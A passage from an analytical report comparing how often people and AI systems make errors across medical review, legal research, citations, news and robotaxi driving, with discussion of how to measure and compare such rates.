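| Data correct, as a share of what was extracted | 99.2% | 98.9% |

(The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.) Nearly all the errors with both methods were omissions. About 99% of the numbers that either method produced were correct. Using Claude led to fewer missed items and saved a median of 41 minutes per study, but made no clear difference to major errors.

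The confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because they match what one gets by treating all 9,341 items as independent, and one confusing paper can cause a dozen errors at once. The other weakness is that Gartlehner and colleagues measured Claude and a checker working together. Their figures don't show how many errors Claude made by itself or how many the checker caught, so they can't support a claim that the model is more accurate than a person.

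otto-SR, a system for automating reviews, has been tested without a human checker. Cao (2025), in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, describes how OpenAI's GPT-4.1 screens the papers and o3-mini-high extracts the data. The people on the other side were graduate-level researchers.

A later version of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports that, on 4,495 data points from 495 studies, otto-SR got 6.9% wrong and the people got 20.3% wrong. In screening, otto-SR missed 3.3% of the relevant papers and the people missed 18.3%. Otto-SR kept 2.1% of the irrelevant papers and the people kept 1.9%. Missing a relevant paper matters more than keeping an irrelevant one, because someone will read the kept papers again and discard the irrelevant ones, but nobody rechecks the rejected ones.

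otto-SR's lead of about 13 percentage points is large, but it depends on how careful the people were. Their error rate was 20.3%, nearly twice the 11.0% in Gartlehner and colleagues' study. Against people with an 11.0% error rate, the lead would shrink to about four points, though the two studies used different reviews and definitions of error, so their rates aren't strictly comparable. The developers also ran the test themselves.

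Blinded adjudicators checked the original reviews' data before it was used as the answer key for data extraction. The key for screening was the original reviewers' decisions, which may have been incomplete. When otto-SR redid 12 published reviews from Cochrane, an organization known for rigorous medical reviews, it found 114 eligible studies where the original reviewers had found 64. Some of the extra studies may have been newer, because otto-SR was also updating the reviews. With the new data, which people had checked, the results of two reviews became statistically significant and those of one stopped being significant.

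Many studies in this field can't show that a model beats people, because they use people's answers as the answer key. They measure agreement with people, and the human error rate is zero by definition. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* (Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, 2025) compared data extracted by ChatGPT and a research tool called Elicit with data that two people had extracted from 30 articles. Elicit scored 92% and ChatGPT about 90%. If the two people had overlooked a figure and a model had found it, the model's answer would have counted as an error.

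### Summaries of scientific papers

A summary can mislead by stating a real finding too broadly. Suppose a trial finds that a drug lowered blood pressure in 200 middle-aged men over six weeks. "The drug lowered blood pressure in the trial" is accurate, but "the drug lowers blood pressure" claims more than the trial showed. The second wording counts as both an omission, because it drops the limits of the study, and an unsupported claim, because it is too broad.

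Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, checked 4,900 summaries by ten models for overgeneralization. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. Those percentages are based on comparisons with the original papers. The models also overgeneralized more often than people did in their own summaries.

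Peters and Chin-Yee also found that newer models tended to do worse than older ones. This is unusual, and may have to do with training that rewards answers people like, since a flat general claim reads better than one qualified by ages and durations. They suggest using settings that make a model's output less random, and testing models specifically for overgeneralization.

### Legal research

The testing company Vals AI has published two comparisons of AI products with lawyers. The first, from February 2025, tested products such as Harvey and Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel on tasks that included summarizing documents, editing contracts and building chronologies, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). The second, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), covered legal research.

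Law firms supplied 200 questions about American law with reference answers, and Vals AI later dropped one faulty question. Lawyers from one US firm had two weeks to answer and could use any research tool except generative AI. In July 2025, Vals AI put the same questions to ChatGPT and to three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. At least two lawyers or law librarians marked each answer without knowing its source.

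On the questions they answered, the legal products were 78% to 81% accurate and ChatGPT was 80% accurate. The lawyers scored 71%, according to a press release from Alexi's maker on Business Wire. When citations and presentation also counted, the AI products scored 74% to 78% and the lawyers 69%. Vals AI gives no margins of error, but with 199 questions they could be as large as six percentage points either way, so the weakest product's lead over the lawyers is doubtful.

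Markers could give partial credit for an incomplete answer, so these scores can't be converted directly into error rates. The lawyers gave fewer answers that scored zero than the AI products did. Vals AI thinks the lawyers' answers were often right but brief, and lost points for leaving out parts of the reference answer. Some of the AI products' zeros were for crashes or admissions that the product couldn't find the source, which a client would prefer to a confident wrong answer.

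Vals AI states in its report that the AI products beat the lawyers on 75% of questions, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers won by an average of 9 points where they did better. Together these figures would put the AI products about 21 points ahead overall (0.75 × 31 − 0.25 × 9), but the headline results put them 5 to 9 points ahead. The margins must have been calculated some other way, so the overall scores are safer to quote.

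The biggest weakness is the choice of products. Vendors, unlike the lawyers, could withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* says that all the market leaders were missing. If products that did badly were more likely to withdraw, the published scores make AI look better than it is in the products lawyers actually use. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

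*Hallucination-Free?*, a Stanford study that lawyers also quote, has no human comparison. Varun Magesh and colleagues put about 200 legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in 2024, and reported that the tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of them. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if the source it cited didn't support it.

The study shows that these tools hallucinated, although some of the advertising had promised they would not, and that a lawyer who relied on them without opening the cited cases would sometimes have been misled. It also shows that every tool got at least 17% of the questions wrong, so lawyers who got fewer than 17% of the same questions wrong would have done better than all of the tools.

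No lawyer answered the study's questions, and the researchers had made many of them deliberately hard, for instance by building in a false assumption. The study therefore doesn't show whether lawyers make more or fewer errors than the tools. The lawyers' 71% from the Vals report can't be compared with the tools' results in this study, because it comes from different questions marked in a different way.

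Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports that an automated detector flagged as unsupported 11.79% of 40,452 claims in summaries by a tool used across seven hospitals. In a small trial, the detector had disagreed with physicians on about 3% of claims, so some of those flags may be wrong. The figure also doesn't show how many unsupported claims doctors make when they summarize the same records.

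### Who made fewer errors

Each cell names the side that did better.

| Work and AI system | False or unsupported statements | Omissions | Potential harm or worst errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries, San Francisco (GPT-4 Turbo) | Physicians on inaccuracies, no clear difference on hallucinations | Physicians | Physicians |
| Discharge summaries, Netherlands (2025 tool) | No clear difference | Physicians | Not rated |
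| Short clinical texts (GPT-4) | Model | Model | Model, slightly |
| Notes on recorded visits (Suki, 2024) | Physicians | AI scribe | Not rated |
| Notes on simulated visits (11 scribes) | Clinicians | Clinicians | Not rated |
| Data extraction (Claude plus a human checker) | Little difference | Claude with checker | No clear difference |
| Screening papers (GPT-4.1) | Little difference | Model | Not rated |
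| Data extraction (o3-mini-high) | Model, all errors counted together | Not separated | Not rated |
| Science summaries (ten models) | People, on overgeneralization | Not separated | Not rated |
| Legal research (four products, July 2025) | AI products, on average accuracy | AI products, probably | Lawyers, who had fewer zero scores |

The results are mixed. In the San Francisco study, the doctors made things up about as often as the model did, and the model left things out more often, which contradicts the popular idea that models invent things while people forget them.

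Omissions follow a rough pattern. Models tended to leave out less than people when someone had specified what to look for, as in data extraction, or when there was little to read, but people left out less when the task was to pick what mattered from days of notes. The simulated visits don't fit this pattern, perhaps because the scribe didn't pick up everything that was said. Researchers could test whether specifying what to look for explains the difference by giving a model a checklist for each discharge summary and seeing whether its omissions fall to the doctors' level.

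All of the named models are old. GPT-4 dates from early 2023, and even the newest system, the ChatGPT that Vals AI tested, is from the summer of 2025. Their age matters most in the studies where people did better. If a model from early 2025 missed fewer relevant papers than graduate researchers, its successors probably do too. But GPT-4 Turbo's omissions in 2024 are weak evidence about a model released this year, which may well do better than the same doctors. Newer models may not improve on every kind of error, since Peters and Chin-Yee found that overgeneralization got worse.

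Researchers could test whether the San Francisco physicians still make fewer errors than a current model. The model would summarize the same 100 hospital stays, and reviewers would mark its summaries alongside the physicians' existing ones under the original rules.

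## Comparing rates measured in separate studies: references, news and driving

Matched comparisons are slow and expensive, and for most kinds of work nobody has run one. Public arguments about people and models therefore tend to rely on separate-rate comparisons, which set a human error rate from one study beside a machine error rate from another. Both rates may be sound and the comparison still worthless, because the two studies can differ in at least five ways:

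- Definition of an error. One study may count every slip and the other only serious mistakes.
- Unit. One may divide errors by claims and the other by documents.
- Difficulty. One may use ordinary work and the other questions chosen to cause trouble.
- Detection effort. If people and models both get 10% of items wrong, but one study's checkers find every error and the other's find half, the published rates will be 10% and 5%.
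- Period. A human rate from 2005 may still hold, while a machine rate from early 2025 probably doesn't.

### Misquoted papers and invented ones

Medical researchers have been checking each other's references since the 1980s. They call it a citation error when a detail such as a page number is wrong, and a quotation error when the cited paper doesn't support the claim. A quotation in this sense can be a paraphrase. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies covering about 32,000 quotations, and estimated that 16.9% were wrong and that 8.0% seriously misrepresented the source.

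One minor error was a reference to "42 patients" where the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. A serious error was a firm claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome, citing sources that never mentioned the condition. The error rate hasn't improved in four decades, but it varies so much between studies that a new study could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%.

Ten years earlier, in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (2015), the same two researchers, Jergas and Baethge, had put the total much higher, at 25.4%. Most of the drop since then comes from a change of unit. Some of the older studies had divided the number of wrong quotations by the number of references, which inflates the rate because authors cite the same paper 1.56 times on average. When Baethge and Jergas corrected for this, the 28 studies behind the 2015 figure gave 17.0%. Mogull's *Accuracy of cited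 "facts" in medical research articles* made a similar correction and got 14.5% instead of 24.1%. The old figure is still in use. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* quotes researchers who write that about one in four references in medical journals contains errors.

Studies of models have mostly looked for a different fault, references to papers that don't exist. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT-5, which could search the web, for orthopedic treatment recommendations with supporting references. They counted 7.1% of its 2,736 references as fabricated, but some of these may be real papers, because the category includes anything not indexed in PubMed, the main index of medical research. Another 49.3% were correct in all seven details that the graders checked, including the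 title and PubMed number.

Seifi and Seyfi (2026) found higher rates with web search switched off. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, they told three models to list exactly ten recent papers on each of ten topics in the intensive care of brain patients, and not to invent any. The share of invented papers was 8% for DeepSeek-V3, 27% for GPT-5.3 and 50% for Grok-4. The lack of search may not explain the higher rates, because *GhostCite* (2026) reports that online search had no consistent effect on the share of invalid references, which ranged from 14% to 95% across 13 models. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) gives a range of 11% to 57% for ten models.

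Some of this spread comes from how difficult the task is. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, the older GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression, but 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder, which have smaller literatures. The instructions matter too, because Seifi and Seyfi's models had to produce ten references, whereas a human author who knows of only six good papers can stop at six.

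The rate at which people misquote, 16.9%, can't validly be compared with either of ChatGPT-5's error rates for references, because they measure different kinds of error. ChatGPT-5 looks more careful than people if we count only the 7.1% of its references that it invents, but less careful if we count the 51% in which it gets some detail wrong.

| Error | Published papers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| The cited paper doesn't exist | about 0.004% of references | 7% (ChatGPT-5, search available), 8% to 50% (three models, no search) |
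| Some detail of the reference is wrong, or the paper doesn't exist | not measured in these studies | 51% (ChatGPT-5), 23% to 73% (the same three models) |
| The paper exists but doesn't support the claim | 16.9% of quotations (includes second-hand ones) | not measured in these studies |

The 0.004% figure comes from an audit of biomedical papers by Topaz and colleagues. Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature* reports that they found 4,046 fake references among 97.1 million, or one in 24,000. Not all of these are human errors. HealthDay's *Audit Study Reveals Fabricated References Used in Number of Medical Papers* reports that the share of papers with a fake reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The researchers link the rise to language models, though CIDRAP reports that they also named paper mills (businesses that sell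 fraudulent papers) and changes in how databases index journals as possible causes.

Only the first row has figures for both people and models, and they aren't perfectly comparable. The papers had been through authors, reviewers and editors, while the models' references came straight from the chatbot. The audit probably also missed some fakes. But the gap is too large for these differences to explain easily. Even if the audit caught only one in every hundred fakes, the true rate would be about 0.4%, far below ChatGPT-5's 7.1%. It is reasonable to conclude that these models invented references much more often than people do. The newest models may do better, but they would have to improve enormously to match the human rate of one in 24,000.

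The errors in the first and last rows also have different consequences. A quick search exposes an invented paper, even when, as CIDRAP notes, the fake is correctly formatted and names real researchers, whereas someone has to read a misquoted paper to discover the problem. But a misquoted paper still contains some evidence, unlike an invented one. Bernstein and colleagues didn't check whether the real papers that ChatGPT-5 listed supported its recommendations, so their study can't show whether its misquotation rate is higher or lower than the 16.9% rate for human authors.

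### A count of court filings with no denominator

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI hallucinations, which are mostly invented precedents. It held 1,522 cases at the end of May 2026. By 23 November it held 2,334, as Robert (2026) reported in the ABA Journal's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

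This total is a count, not an error rate, though people often quote it as evidence that AI is unreliable in legal work. Nobody knows how many filings people used AI to write over the period. If it was 100,000, then 2,334 would be 2.3% of them, and if it was ten million, 0.02%. The database also includes only cases where a court noticed the problem and discussed it, so the number of filings with invented citations must be higher. Charlotin, who has read more of these decisions than almost anyone, told Robert that he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

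There is also no human count to compare it with. Charlotin leaves out fake citations that have nothing to do with AI, and many of the people in the database aren't lawyers. Of the 50 most recent decisions listed at the end of May, 30 involved people representing themselves, who might also have made serious legal mistakes without a chatbot. Vals AI's matched test of legal research is much better evidence about whether people or language models make fewer errors.

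A count without a denominator can still show a trend if the effort to find cases stays the same. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools for the decline. Lawyers may also have become more careful, or judges may have stopped remarking on the problem because it is so familiar.

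Part of the decline may also disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions from the recent quarters. The total grew by 812 between the end of May and 23 November. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, and June had a third of the second quarter's cases, then only about 640 of those cases were decided from June onward. The other 170 or so would be older decisions that he found late.

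### Newspaper stories and AI news answers

In 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, tested how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answer questions about the news. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries took part (EBU, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025). The EBU's press release (2025) reports that 20% of the answers had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. 76% of Gemini's answers had significant problems of some kind, more than twice the rate of the other assistants, largely because it handled sources badly.

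The test repeated part of an earlier BBC study, and the full report by the BBC and EBU notes some improvement since then. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports that the EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Without a newer round, the percentages describe assistants now more than a year old.

Researchers have measured errors in newspapers for much longer. Since 1936, American researchers have sent published stories to the people who appear in them and asked what the reporter got wrong. Scott Maier ran the largest of these studies, which covered 4,800 articles in 14 American newspapers, according to Stray. Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl used the same method in *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy*. Sources found factual errors in 48% of the American stories, 52% of the Italian ones and 60% of the Swiss ones.

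The 20% figure for AI assistants and the 48% figure for American newspapers are based on very different definitions of error, so they don't show that the assistants are more than twice as accurate.

| | AI assistants (BBC and EBU) | American newspapers (Maier) |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Answers to questions about the news | Published stories |
| Who looked for errors | Journalists at public broadcasters | People who had been sources for the story |
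| What counted | Major accuracy problems | Any factual error that a source reported |
| Matters of judgment | Reviewers decided what was major | Left out of the 48%; including them raises it to 61% |
| Period | 2025 | Published in 2005 |

Several of these differences make the newspapers look worse. Maier's figure includes small mistakes, while the EBU's includes only major ones. The people checking the stories also had firsthand knowledge. A fire chief knows how many trucks went to the fire, but a journalist reviewing a chatbot's answer may have only other news reports to compare it with. If those reports had the wrong number and the chatbot repeated it, the reviewer might mark the answer correct. News stories may also contain more facts than chatbot answers, which would give them more chances to include a mistake.

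Sources can also be wrong, and some want a more flattering story. For *Newspaper Errors*, Tillinghast also asked the reporters, who disputed most of the errors that sources had alleged. He concluded that many of these were differences of opinion, often about what the reporter had emphasized or left out. The factual errors that Maier counted should be less open to this objection, but in another of his studies, which Slate describes, he assumed that the sources were right.

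That study also had missing replies, as most surveys do. About 69% of 3,600 sources replied, and they found factual errors in 1,220 stories, about half of those they reviewed. The error rate would be 34% if every story without a reply had been error-free, and 65% if every one had contained an error. The newspapers ran corrections for 23 of the 1,220 flawed stories, fewer than 2%, so someone counting published corrections would have found about one-fiftieth as many flawed stories as the sources did.

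A fair test would be relatively simple to run. Researchers could choose recent local events, ask an AI assistant about each one, and send its answer and a newspaper's story to the same firsthand sources. The two texts would be the same length, and the sources would mark factual errors in both on the same form, without knowing which one the AI wrote. The newspaper studies are good evidence that professional writers make many small mistakes, and the EBU's test is good evidence that AI assistants made serious ones in 2025, but together they don't establish which group made fewer.

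### Waymo's crash rate per mile

Road safety researchers have done far more to make separate rates comparable. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes a comparison of its cars with human drivers in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no one at the wheel. They were in 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They were in about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the 58 that human drivers would have had.

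To calculate the crash rate for human drivers, Waymo's researchers start with police records of crashes and official estimates of the miles people drive. They keep only the data for passenger vehicles on the kinds of road that the robotaxis use, and exclude freeways.

A fair comparison of robotaxis with human drivers also has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then run into each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 per 100 miles. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles and collides with someone else's car has one crash in 100 miles, which looks twice as bad although each driver had the same record. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles per mile for both. An average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting crashes instead would nearly double the robotaxis' apparent rate relative to people's.

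The next adjustment is for where the driving happens. In a hypothetical city, people crash twice per million miles in the suburbs and six times downtown. If 80% of human driving is in the suburbs, the city's average is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.8. A robotaxi company that does 75% of its driving downtown should be compared with 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 6 = 5.0. If the company's rate were 3, it would be worse than the city's average but much better than the human rate on the same mix of streets. In Waymo's figures, the human rate is 1.95 in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so a single national average would be a poor benchmark for either city.

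Federal researchers estimate that 32% of crashes with injuries are never reported to the police, while robotaxi companies must report every alleged injury. Waymo therefore raises the human rate by counting every 68 reported crashes as 100. This adjustment favors Waymo, but without it the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and the robotaxis would still have 74% fewer crashes with injuries.

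Waymo produced the analysis itself, which is a reason for caution. But the crash reports are public, anyone can download the data, and the method comes from peer-reviewed papers such as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues). More importantly, the result applies only to the places and conditions in the data. Analysts have pointed out that the cars travel only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The data include almost no driving in snow. The benchmark isn't adjusted for time of day, because nobody records how many miles people drive at each hour.

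The result also depends on which drivers the benchmark includes. This one covers everyone on the road, including drunk drivers, people looking at their phones and people in old cars. That is the right comparison for asking whether robotaxis make a city's streets safer than they are now, but someone who drives sober and attentively would want a comparison with similar drivers. In other research, Waymo compares its software with a model of an alert, unimpaired driver, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers without knowing how many miles people drive while alert and unimpaired.

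The average also combines types of crash with different results. Robotaxis had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer in which one vehicle hit another from behind. All these figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

### What the method would need for text

The mile works as a unit for comparing human and automated driving because cars record it automatically and it means much the same for both. Text has no equivalent unit. Answers vary too much in length, errors per word would favor writers who pad, and no office records how many factual claims its staff make.

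One way around this is to count finished jobs of a standard kind, such as tax returns or insurance decisions, since firms already know how many they complete. They could then count an event that is as hard to dispute as an airbag deployment, such as the tax authority requiring an amended return. This would leave out small errors, as Waymo mostly does by concentrating on injuries.

The human rate would need adjusting for difficulty, as Waymo adjusts for location. If a firm sends simple returns to the model and complicated ones to accountants, the accountants will have more amended returns even if they are better at both. The adjustment would require grouping returns by difficulty and measuring how often accountants make errors in each group.

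Unreported errors are probably the hardest problem. When very few errors come to light, a small mistake about the share that does can double or halve the estimated total. The police learn of about 68% of crashes with injuries, so researchers multiply the reported number by 1.47. If the true share were 60%, the right multiplier would be 1.67, a modest change. Newspapers corrected about 2% of the stories that sources found wrong, so a researcher working from corrections would have to multiply by 50. If the true share were 1%, the right multiplier would be 100.

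Researchers can fix this by checking a random sample of finished work by people and models with equal care, instead of relying on reports. This takes a lot of effort, and a study in which the same reviewers check the same kind of work from both is already close to a matched comparison.

### How many clean trials a low error rate takes

A small sample can't establish a low error rate, even if it contains no errors. If a model's true error rate is p and its errors are independent, it gets through n trials without one with probability (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time is the one for which

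(1 − p)^n = 0.05

and for small p this gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 answers without an error, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean answers. If a single error turns up, it takes about 4,750.

Waymo's cars had no serious-injury crashes in 67.1 million miles in Los Angeles, so by this rule the upper limit on their rate is 3/67.1, or about 0.045 per million miles. The human rate there is 0.15, so the robotaxis are clearly doing better. They also had none in Atlanta, but over only 8.6 million miles. The upper limit there is 0.35 and the human rate is 0.22, so the Atlanta record doesn't yet show that the robotaxis have a lower rate than people.

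Under the rule, a developer would have to find no fakes among about 72,000 references to show that its model invents papers no more often than the rate of one in 24,000 that Topaz and colleagues found. The studies of ChatGPT-5 and of the three models without search examined about 3,000 references in total.

The trials also have to be independent, and in text they often aren't. Bernstein and colleagues noticed that when ChatGPT-5 got a journal's name wrong, it usually got the volume and page numbers wrong too. If a tester asks 3,000 questions about only 30 documents, and a model's answers about each document tend to be all right or all wrong, a run with no errors is closer to 30 independent trials than to 3,000. The upper limit on the error rate would then be about 10% rather than 0.1%.

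## Whether errors fall in the same places and can be caught

Errors that come in groups make a model hard to test, but they can make its work easier to check, because a supervisor who finds one error knows where to look for others. People who think machine errors differ in kind from human errors doubt that supervisors can rely on this. They tend to say that machine errors are harder to predict and notice than human errors, and more alike from one copy of a model to the next. Researchers have tested some of these claims, mostly since 2024.

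### Errors on the same puzzles

In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) compared the wrong answers that people and language models gave to puzzles from ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, cell by cell. The human answers came from an earlier experiment with more than 1,700 participants. The machine answers came from Qwen3.5-27B and from GPT-OSS-120B at three levels of reasoning effort, with ten tries at each of 400 puzzles.

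To find the rule behind a wrong answer, the researchers started with a short program for the correct rule. They had another language model edit a few lines, then checked whether the edited program produced the same wrong answer. It did for 49% of people's errors and for 51% to 63% of the models'.

In one puzzle, the odd shape out should turn red and the others blue. The most common wrong answer fits a rule that turns the rightmost shape red, which works in the first two examples but not the third. Using the wrong feature in this way was the most common kind of error for people and for both models.

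| | Right on one attempt | Share of reconstructed errors that used the wrong feature |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 64% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 62% |
| People | 59.9% | 45% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 43% |

The last column is based on fewer puzzles for the models than for people, so small differences in it mean little. People and models both tended to settle on rules simpler than the right one, and some of their rules fitted only part of the evidence.

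LeGris and colleagues trained classifiers to tell human errors from machine errors. Given one of each on the same puzzle, the classifiers correctly picked out the machine's error 65% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the two machine setups that were more accurate than people, the figure fell to between 57% and 63%, which could be chance. The classifiers used only counts of the operations in each program, so a better classifier might tell the errors apart more often. Still, these results are evidence against the idea that machine errors are nothing like human ones.

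People and models differed more in which puzzles they got wrong. The correlation between people's success rates and a model's, puzzle by puzzle, was only 0.30 to 0.34, where 1 means both found the same puzzles hard and 0 means no relation. Between one model setup and another, it was 0.49 to 0.82. Knowing which puzzles people find hard therefore helps only a little in anticipating where a model will fail, as the difference-in-kind view predicts. However, three of the four setups use the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, which accounts for some of the agreement between them.

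The results vary by task. *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026) tested people and AI models, including some built for video, on predicting physical events in short clips. The correlation between how difficult the clips were for people and for models was 0.38, close to the ARC result. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), which used 160 problems about finding the best explanation, reports a higher correlation of 0.67 between people's accuracy and the share of models that got each problem right. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) studied everyday reasoning and found that in 15 of 22 comparisons, one small model agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with each other. People and models may fail in more similar places on verbal problems than on visual ones, but four studies are too few to establish that.

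### Slips in newspaper text

LeGris and colleagues removed answers that were wrong in only one or two cells, because many of these were probably misclicks. They also removed blank grids and copies of the examples. Their comparison therefore covers misunderstandings but leaves out slips, which are among the most typical human errors.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) classified 234 corrections that the Japanese newspaper Nikkei printed between 2020 and 2023. In 49 of them, or 21%, the writer had chosen a wrong character with the right sound, changed the number of digits in a figure, or confused a unit or period. One article had "two tons" instead of 20,000 tons, and another gave a figure per barrel that should have been per gallon. They then searched about 620 hallucinated answers from two tests of language models for the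 same kinds of error and found one.

The wrong characters occur because Japanese writers usually type the sound of a word and then pick from a list of characters that share it, a step that a model skips. The other slips are less conclusive, because the hallucinations were short answers to questions, which offer fewer chances to confuse units than a business story does. Researchers had also deliberately induced more than half of the hallucinations. The corrections include only errors that somebody noticed, and newspapers correct a tiny share of their mistakes.

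The largest group of corrections, 57 of the 234, fixed a wrong name, such as Washington State for Oregon State. Models often make this mistake too, and many of the hallucinated answers named the wrong person or thing of the right type, such as another former prime minister. An editor who checks names would therefore catch many errors of both kinds, while checking zeros and units would catch a fair number of human errors but very few hallucinations.

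### Predicting where a model will fail

The best-known evidence that models fail on easy tasks is now mainly of historical interest. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical tasks such as reformatting a list. They also asked people how hard the items looked, and the models made more errors on the items that people expected to be hard. But with few exceptions, no level of difficulty was free of errors. A model that could add very long numbers might fail at "Add 3913 and 92", and GPT-4 had improved on its predecessor mainly on the harder items.

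A safe zone matters because people can stop checking answers that fall within it. The newer models in the study also declined fewer questions, and often gave plausible wrong answers where older ones had produced nothing usable. The study left out models that use tools or reason at length, so it provides little evidence about current products, which can do arithmetic by running code.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, shows that failures are far from random. The team rated 16,108 questions on the 18 scales that Romero and colleagues later recalibrated, and trained a simple program to predict from the ratings whether a given model would answer correctly. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the program rated the first as more likely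 to be answered correctly about 84% of the time, averaged over 15 models. On benchmarks left out of its training, the figure fell to 75%, and to 71% for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study.

Schneier and Sanders described machine mistakes as seemingly random, but a program with the right data can predict many of them. Most users have no such program and have to generalize from what they have seen a model do.

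Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalize from a model's answer to one question to its likely performance on another. Participants guessed how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then change their guess. The dataset contains 18,972 of these judgments across 79 kinds of task. For most random pairs of questions, nobody changed their guess, but people did generalize between questions that seemed related, and they were sometimes badly wrong. One Llama model solved an economics problem about saving and spending but failed a plain arithmetic problem, and it tracked soccer players who swapped positions in one puzzle but not in a nearly identical one.

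Vafa and colleagues also show that a more capable model can make more errors in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user soon learns to give the first model only arithmetic and gets no errors. After seeing the second model solve hard calculus problems, the same user trusts it with all three subjects. If the questions are divided evenly among the subjects, a third of the second model's answers are wrong.

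Their data showed some sign of this. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4's performance matched people's expectations better than that of seven other models. When the researchers weighted errors as a very cautious user would, GPT-4 came last. The gap was small, though (0.379 against 0.392 for the best), and the expectations came from a program trained on the survey answers. The study also didn't test how well people generalize about other people, so it can't show that a new colleague's mistakes would surprise them less. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reported that people expect an AI's different abilities to go together even after seeing evidence that they don't, which may be one reason for the surprises.

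### Running the same task again

Even a user who knows which tasks a model can do may not know whether it will do them today. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models as agents on two sets of tasks, one for general assistants and one for airline customer service. Each model did each task five times. If p is the share of a task's runs that succeed, the consistency score is the average over all tasks of

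(2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds on all five runs or fails on all five. It scores 0.36 if the agent succeeds on four runs and 0.04 if it succeeds on three. The score therefore measures whether a user can learn what to expect from the agent, separately from how often the agent is right.

Consistency was low for all 15 models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Over about two years of releases, accuracy improved much more than reliability. Calibration did improve noticeably, but a model can be well calibrated on average even if its confidence is no higher when it succeeds than when it fails. On the assistant tasks, the models' confidence did not get better at distinguishing successes from failures, and in some of the newest models it got worse.

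Rewording a request can also cause errors. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), GPT-5 followed instructions about the number of words 96% of the time, and 88% when it also had to handle variations of the same request to score. The smaller Qwen3-32B dropped from 83% to 40%. *Beyond accuracy* tested 12 models three times each on medical assessment. Several were flawless on one run and failed completely on another, so a single test could have ranked them near the top.

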